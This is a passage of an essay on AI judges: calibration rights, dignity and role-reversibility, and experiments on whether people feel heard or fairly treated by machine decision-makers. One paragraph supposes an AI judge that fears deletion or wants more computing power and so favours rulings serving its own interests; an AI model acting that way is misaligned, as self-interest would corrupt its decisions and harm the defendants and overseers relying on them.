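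Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, instead of a right to a human decision. He thinks it would usually address worries about due process, privacy and discrimination better. In statistics, a risk score is calibrated if the predicted rates match the real ones. For example, about 30% of the tenants whom a program rates as 30% likely to miss a payment should miss one.

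Calibration in that narrow sense would protect people very little. Suppose 300 of 1,000 tenants will miss a payment. A program that gave every tenant a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell reliable tenants from unreliable ones. A calibrated program can also have different error rates for different groups, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. Huq clearly wants the right to cover more than calibration, so courts would have to decide which standards of accuracy and fairness it includes and which take priority when they conflict.

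Under a strong version of the right, Robodebt's victims would have had an excellent case. Daniel would have no complaint about the AI judge if it performed as well as described. He would also have no special claim to the indifferent human, and he would have a reason to avoid her if she made more mistakes.

Huq considers how machine decisions affect accuracy, the person subject to them, the quality of government and third parties. A defender of role-reversibility can object that this leaves out equal standing between judge and judged, which concerns who may judge at all. In Stone and Mittelstadt's terms, a well-calibrated system shows that someone is using power well, but not whether they were entitled to it.

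This mattered less for courts in 2020, because Huq thought technical limits would restrict what machines could decide. Machines needed many similar past cases to learn from, which ruled out much of what civil and criminal trials decide, though not decisions about welfare, hiring, bail or sentencing. GPT-5's rulings in the invented damages case suggest that this limit has weakened. If technical limits no longer keep machines from deciding court cases, people who object to their use will need a moral argument.

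### When dignity favours the machine

If dignity means equal standing, people can invoke it against human judges as well as AI judges, because human rulings can depend on which judge hears the case. Tasioulas cites a finding from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, that one American judge admitted 5% of asylum applicants and another admitted 88%. The judges may have seen somewhat different cases, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. A refugee assigned to the stricter judge may be refused because of that assignment, and Kahneman and his colleagues think the unfairness may itself violate human rights. They still do not recommend replacing judges with machines, mainly because they expect people to resist.

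Tasioulas replies that some questions have more than one reasonable answer, so what looks like random variation may reflect different but defensible ways of weighing values. That could explain why one judge gives Daniel two years and another gives him two and a half, but it cannot plausibly explain the gap between 5% and 88%.

Errors support a similar argument. Suppose human judges deciding whether to hold 1,000 defendants before trial would needlessly jail 100 of them, and an AI system would needlessly jail 60 without releasing any more defendants who are dangerous. If the court keeps the human judges out of respect for the defendants, it needlessly jails 40 more people. Nobody can identify them in advance, but any of them could fairly object that respecting defendants should have included taking more care not to jail them needlessly.

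Flint, Michigan, where many homes had hazardous water pipes, made a similar trade. Huq reports that the city had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding the pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it went back to having people choose where to look, and they found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The residents had good reason to distrust officials who wanted them to rely on a tool they could not inspect. But the change left some families with hazardous pipes for longer, and they were not treated with more respect because a person had made the decision.

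The argument applies only when a decision depends on a fact, such as whether a pipe is defective or a defendant would flee. No such fact fixes exactly how many years Daniel deserves. A court also owes people reasonable care, not the best possible method, so it would not automatically have a duty to use a slightly better machine. And a machine's accuracy does not establish that whoever runs it has the authority to decide. But a state that refuses to use a much better method that is available when people's liberty is at stake needs a stronger reason than their dignity in the abstract, especially if the humans it prefers are indifferent.

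An opt-out might preserve injustice, even though it seems to satisfy both sides by letting each defendant choose the treatment he considers respectful. Where human judges favour one ethnic group, members of that group would use their right to choose humans and keep receiving lighter sentences, while everyone else would choose the machine. A court could prevent this only by sending everyone to the same kind of judge, which would deny some defendants their choice.

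### If machines could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson leave open the possibility of machine judges in the future. They write, partly in jest, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Taken seriously, this means that an AI could judge Daniel once a court could also judge the AI.

A law that let courts try AI systems would not be enough to put an AI in Daniel's position, because the punishment would also have to take away something the AI valued. A court can already order an engineer to delete a program, but that order meets this condition only if deletion matters to the program. The punishment might also have to be comparable to what Daniel faces, and it's unclear how two years in prison compares with anything a court could do to a system that can run in many copies and be restored from a backup.

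Ebrahimi Afrouzi's reply would also be weaker if the AI were vulnerable. The adult who disliked cake could be trusted to cut it fairly because he wanted none. An AI that feared deletion or wanted more computing power would have interests, and might favour rulings that served them or defendants that resembled it. Society would then have the same reason to make the AI subject to its own rulings as it has with human judges.

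If a machine had self-consciousness and shared our vulnerability, Susienka would have to give up her claims about both and would be left with the obligations that humans have to one another. These would be hard to defend on the basis of species alone. If they come from living under common institutions, an AI that belonged to those institutions and had something to lose in them might have these obligations too. Tasioulas's point about mercy might still hold, since a being that could suffer might never have been a child or expected to grow old. Huq's test would not change, because he compares how well decisions are made, not who could suffer from them.

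Building such a machine would also be open to a serious objection. An engineer who gave an AI the capacity to suffer so that it could qualify as a judge would be creating a being that others could harm, in order to make the courts more acceptable to humans. If the AI had moral standing, this would come close to treating it merely as an instrument, the wrong that the appeal to dignity was meant to prevent. The AI would also have its own claim to role-reversibility if it were a defendant, because a human judge could never face deletion.

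## Experiments on whether people feel heard and fairly treated by a machine

Susienka and Tasioulas argue that a defendant loses something when no human being decides his case, however good the decision is. Experiments can test whether people feel that loss. The most informative ones vary the words of a decision separately from its stated author. A human's decision and a machine's usually differ in both content and source, so people who prefer the human's may think it took more account of what they said, or they may simply have wanted a person to make it.

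### The fear of being treated as an average case

Early studies mostly asked people about machines that could not hold a conversation. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered American students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it, but only about a quarter did when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate.

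In further experiments, they traced this reluctance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular about a patient. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more strongly. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when participants were choosing for somebody else, and when the AI only advised a doctor. The result for personalised care supports the view that people object to a machine's lack of understanding, because the provider was still a machine and only its apparent attention to the individual changed. People may equally have accepted an AI that advised a doctor because they wanted a human to decide.

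In 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people about hypothetical automated decisions, such as those on loans and promotions, and then surveyed larger groups online. They heard a similar worry, and one participant's complaint about "reducing a human being to a percentage" became the title of their paper. Thinking about automation made some complaints worse and softened others, and no style of explanation was consistently best.

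### The same words under different labels

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, tested how people react when a machine responds to their circumstances. They recruited people online, mostly in the United States, to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Some received a reply from another participant, and others received one of similar length from Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot at the time. The researchers told participants that the reply came from a person or from Bing Chat, regardless of who had written it. 456 people rated their replies on seven-point scales.

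A Korean statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiments and Statistical Analysis Practice"), reanalyses the study's public data. The table shows the change in average rating when an AI rather than a person wrote the reply, and when the reply was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written.

| Rating | AI wrote the reply | Label named an AI |
|---|---|---|
| I felt heard | +0.57 | −0.68 |
| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 |
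| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 |
| I felt connected to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 |

Labeling a reply as AI-written reduced how heard people felt by about half a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium effect. The reduction was the same size whether the AI or a person had written the reply. The AI's wording made people feel more heard, which roughly offset the effect of the label, according to USC (2024), the researchers' university. People who knew their reply came from a chatbot therefore felt about as heard as people who knew theirs came from a stranger.

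The label lowered ratings of accuracy less than half as much as it lowered the belief that the responder had understood. Participants may therefore have accepted that a reply summed up what they had said while still doubting that the responder understood them. If so, their doubt was not mainly about whether the responder used information correctly, which is the least demanding sense of machine understanding.

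Bing Chat did well partly because it offered emotional support, while the human responders often gave practical suggestions. Those responders were also untrained strangers. A claimant needs more from an official than sympathy. The widow may feel heard when a caseworker tells her that her situation sounds very hard, even if the caseworker has ignored the evidence about the funeral.

### Whether people miss understanding or care

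Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, removed the difference in wording between human and AI replies by having an AI write all of them. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, they attributed some of the replies to humans. Participants found these replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. The result held for short and long replies, different delays and several language models. Participants who suspected, without being told, that a human responder had used AI rated the reply lower.

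Rubin and colleagues divide empathy into understanding someone, feeling with them and caring about them. They found that the penalty for AI came mainly from replies that emphasised shared emotion and care, so doubt about whether AI can understand was probably not the main reason for it. Participants seem to have been more willing to believe that a machine had grasped their situation than that it felt anything about it. Earlier research summarised by Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) similarly found that people saw AI as unable to truly feel, care or be invested in a relationship.

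Bailey would question this division, because she thinks that fully understanding someone's distress requires feeling. Even so, the finding gives little support to the idea that people penalise AI because they think it gets the facts wrong.

The label also matters less when people can judge the words regardless of who wrote them. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted their views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. The quality of an argument for paying student athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas "I'm so sorry" means less when no one feels the sympathy it expresses.

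A legal decision can contain both reasons and an expression of regret. A widow can check the reasons for a refusal without knowing who wrote them, but the regret may mean something to her only if an official felt it.

### Choosing a human and preferring the machine's reply

Outside experiments, people usually know whether they are dealing with a machine and can sometimes avoid it. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between human and AI replies and labelled every reply truthfully. In three studies, participants imagined situations such as a father's death. In a fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and later received real replies to up to two of them.

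Across the four studies, participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated replies from the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as more empathic and said those replies made them feel more heard. The AI's advantage was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies. It was about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some of them by trained crisis responders, and about 0.26 when people wrote about their own lives.

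Participants also believed that the AI had put in more effort. This is odd if they value human empathy for the effort it takes to give. They may have been judging how much effort a person would have needed to write the same words.

The comparison of ratings in the fourth study has a weakness, because each participant compared a reply from a human and a reply from an AI about different situations, having chosen the source for each. If people took their most painful problems to humans, the humans had the harder task. Assigning the source at random would have ruled this out, but then the researchers could not have studied choice in the same way.

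Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) avoided that problem in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* by asking outsiders to judge replies to other people's situations. According to Wenger and colleagues, the outsiders rated the AI's replies above those of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. Outsiders may find it easier to ignore who or what wrote a reply because they are not the ones who want to be cared about.

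These studies therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. A 2026 review, *AI-Generated Empathy*, also reports that people find AI-written text more empathic, rate the same text as less empathic if they think AI wrote it, and still tend to prefer a human. Whether the AI or the human does better overall depends on how good the human is. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. A better model might write better replies, but that alone would not remove the penalty for text believed to come from AI, since it appears even when the words are identical.

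### Robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) studied perceived fairness among 1,710 Americans. This differs from feeling heard, since a person can feel heard by a judge and still think the trial was unfair. Each participant read one story in which John Smith sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a light sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that someone could work out how much each factor had counted. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

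Participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on a seven-point scale when an algorithm decided than when a person did. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision by 0.31. The gap between algorithm and person did not differ significantly across the three scenarios, although one involved weighing a man's character before sentencing him and another involved looking for a smudge on a lens.

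A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found that human judges were rated 0.58 points fairer than algorithmic ones. A hearing added 0.29 points and interpretability 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between human and algorithmic judges. An algorithm that offered both was therefore rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call this "algorithmic offsetting".

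The gap returns if the human judge also gives John a hearing and an interpretable decision. But agencies decide many benefit claims without a hearing, so the widow might face a choice between an official who reads her form and a machine that lets her explain it.

Surprisingly, participants valued a hearing even before an algorithm. In the story, John would speak to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could then assess his credibility and emotions. Participants may have believed the algorithm could do this, or they may think a person should get to speak regardless of what the listener understands.

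The researchers also estimated how much of the gap in the second experiment different beliefs explained. Doubts about the algorithm's accuracy accounted for 29%, doubts that it had considered all the relevant facts for 27%, doubts that it had understood John's perspective for 12%, and the belief that John had less of a voice for only 2%. About 30% remained unexplained.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia conclude that people care more about "hard" factors such as accuracy than about "soft" ones such as understanding. However, considering all the relevant facts is part of machine understanding in its least demanding sense. Doubts about whether the judge did this and whether it understood John's perspective together explain about 39% of the gap. The estimates are also uncertain because the researchers randomly assigned which judge participants read about, but not what participants believed about the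 judge. Someone who already found the procedure unfair might have said that the algorithm had not understood John for that reason.

### A human who barely looks

Newer experiments add a court in which a judge sees an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. One study varied whether the judge reviewed the case thoroughly or briefly, according to NJB's seminar announcement, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) report the results from 7,651 participants in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Adding a human judge eliminated the gap in perceived fairness, even when the judge's review was minimal. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) similarly found that 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but saw little difference between human judges and judges working with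 AI.

This is some evidence against the view that people mainly want to be understood. A judge who glances at a recommendation learns very little about John, yet her presence made the procedure seem as fair to participants as an ordinary trial. Participants may have wanted someone with authority to be responsible for the decision. They may also have overestimated how much a judge learns from a quick look, and so believed that she understood John.

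Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A patient who did not know how little time Cigna's doctors spent on each denial might well have thought the process fairer because a doctor had signed the letter.

The human judge's involvement closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. This may be because people who expect judges to treat them badly are less reassured by knowing that a judge makes the final decision.

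### Preferring a machine to an official

Distrust of officials can make a machine more attractive. In a survey experiment published by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser in 2021, Black Americans viewed automated traffic enforcement more favourably, relative to enforcement by police officers, when the police force had few Black officers. A red-light camera does not understand the driver, but it spares him a stop in which an officer might search him because of how he looks.

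The legal commentator David Lat writes in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that he would have let a "judge-bot" decide his traffic ticket if it had ruled at once. He points out that human judges have biases and blind spots too. The stakes in his case were low. He also suggests letting people appeal a machine's decision to a human.

People do not always see machines as neutral, though. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, participants who thought they were talking to an AI rated their conversation partner as less neutral, by about half a standard deviation, than did participants who thought they were talking to a person. Someone who distrusts the government may also distrust its software, particularly if officials they distrust chose it.

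Most of these experiments involved Americans judging hypothetical cases or receiving comfort online, and nobody's income or liberty depended on the result. The Philippine job applicants, most of whom chose an AI interviewer when given the choice, were applying for real jobs, but a human still made the hiring decision. Attitudes may be quite different where people expect officials to want bribes, or where a rejected claimant will have no money for food, and experiments with American volunteers are a poor basis for predicting attitudes in either situation.

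### How to separate understanding from source

A label can affect more than one belief at once. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that calling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy among 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain, even if the headline was true or a person had written it, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. People who read that an AI rejected John's request for bail may likewise assume that the AI did not understand him, that nobody cared or checked the result, and that nobody will answer for it.

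If people consistently respond less favorably to the same words when they are labeled "AI", this suggests that the source matters apart from the quality of the words. But participants may want a human because they think only humans understand, so the result doesn't establish that the source matters apart from comprehension. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary understanding and source independently while keeping the decision and its wording the same.

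Suppose volunteers dispute a small payment, and each explains her case in writing to either a person or an AI. In half the cases, the decision-maker shows that it has followed her explanation by restating her argument, answering her questions about it and identifying which facts would change the result. In the other half, the decision-maker admits that it picked a standard letter without reading what she wrote. Everyone then receives the same decision and reasons. The table uses invented ratings to show what to expect if volunteers care only about being understood or only about having a human decide.

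| Decision-maker | If people want understanding | If people want a human |
|---|---|---|
| Person who followed the case | 6 | 6 |
| Person who did not read it | 5 | 6 |
| AI that followed the case | 6 | 5 |
| AI that did not read it | 5 | 5 |

Real ratings would probably fall between these patterns, and the size of each difference would indicate how much each wish matters. The researchers would first need to test their demonstrations of understanding until volunteers thought the AI and the person understood equally well. If volunteers refused to believe that any AI could understand them, the experiment could not separate the two wishes.

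The researchers would also have to keep volunteers' other beliefs the same. For example, a named official could be responsible for the decision in every case, so that volunteers did not prefer the person merely because they could complain about her. Beliefs about caring would be harder to equalise, and Rubin's results suggest that they matter a great deal. The researchers could also let volunteers give up part of the disputed payment to have a person decide, since a choice that costs money is better evidence than a rating.

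The experiments so far suggest different accounts of what people want. Longoni and her colleagues removed resistance to medical AI by describing its care as personalised, which suggests that many patients wanted attention to their own case. Many participants in the experiment by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues seem to have wanted a person, since using a human judge who gave the case almost no attention closed the fairness gap. Both results could be right, because patients and observers of a trial may want different things.

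### What acceptance can and cannot show about legitimacy

Surveys of attitudes can directly test some claims in this debate, such as the claim that people experience every machine decision as an insult. A gap of half a point on a seven-point scale hardly suggests widespread humiliation, although an average can hide a minority who feel deeply insulted. Attitudes also matter in practice. If a government ignores widespread dislike of machine judges, fewer people may comply with the machines' rulings.

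Public approval does not give anyone the right to make these decisions. Suppose a court uses a faulty algorithm to set bail, then hires a judge to glance at each recommendation. If the experiments are right, the public will think the procedure is much fairer. But most of the defendants whom the algorithm wrongly keeps in jail will stay there, because the judge will rarely notice its mistakes.

Lower fairness ratings for rulings labeled "AI" also don't show whether a machine may judge people. The label lowers people's opinion of identical words, so the penalty could be prejudice. If participants rated a ruling as less fair because a woman had signed it, that would not show that women lack the authority to judge. But the penalty could instead be justified. If an impostor in a judge's robes read out a flawless ruling, the losing party would be right to reject it because of who delivered it.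 Surveys can't determine which case the AI penalty resembles more, because that requires an argument about who may judge.

Abiri, who defines legitimacy as public belief, warns against relying on good procedures alone to secure it. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post and publishes its reasons, much as a court would. He thinks such procedures can make the moderation more acceptable but cannot justify giving a private company so much power over public speech. Similarly, after a hearing before an AI judge, people might think better of how it decides cases but still question its authority to decide them.

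People's opinions of AI may also change faster than the reasons for giving it power over them. In Yin, Jia and Wakslak's study, people who felt more positively about AI penalised it less, so the penalty may shrink as AI becomes familiar. If acceptance were all that legitimacy required, a government could make its AI judges legitimate with an advertising campaign, and a scandal could make them illegitimate again. Yet defendants would have the same grounds for complaint after the campaign as before it.
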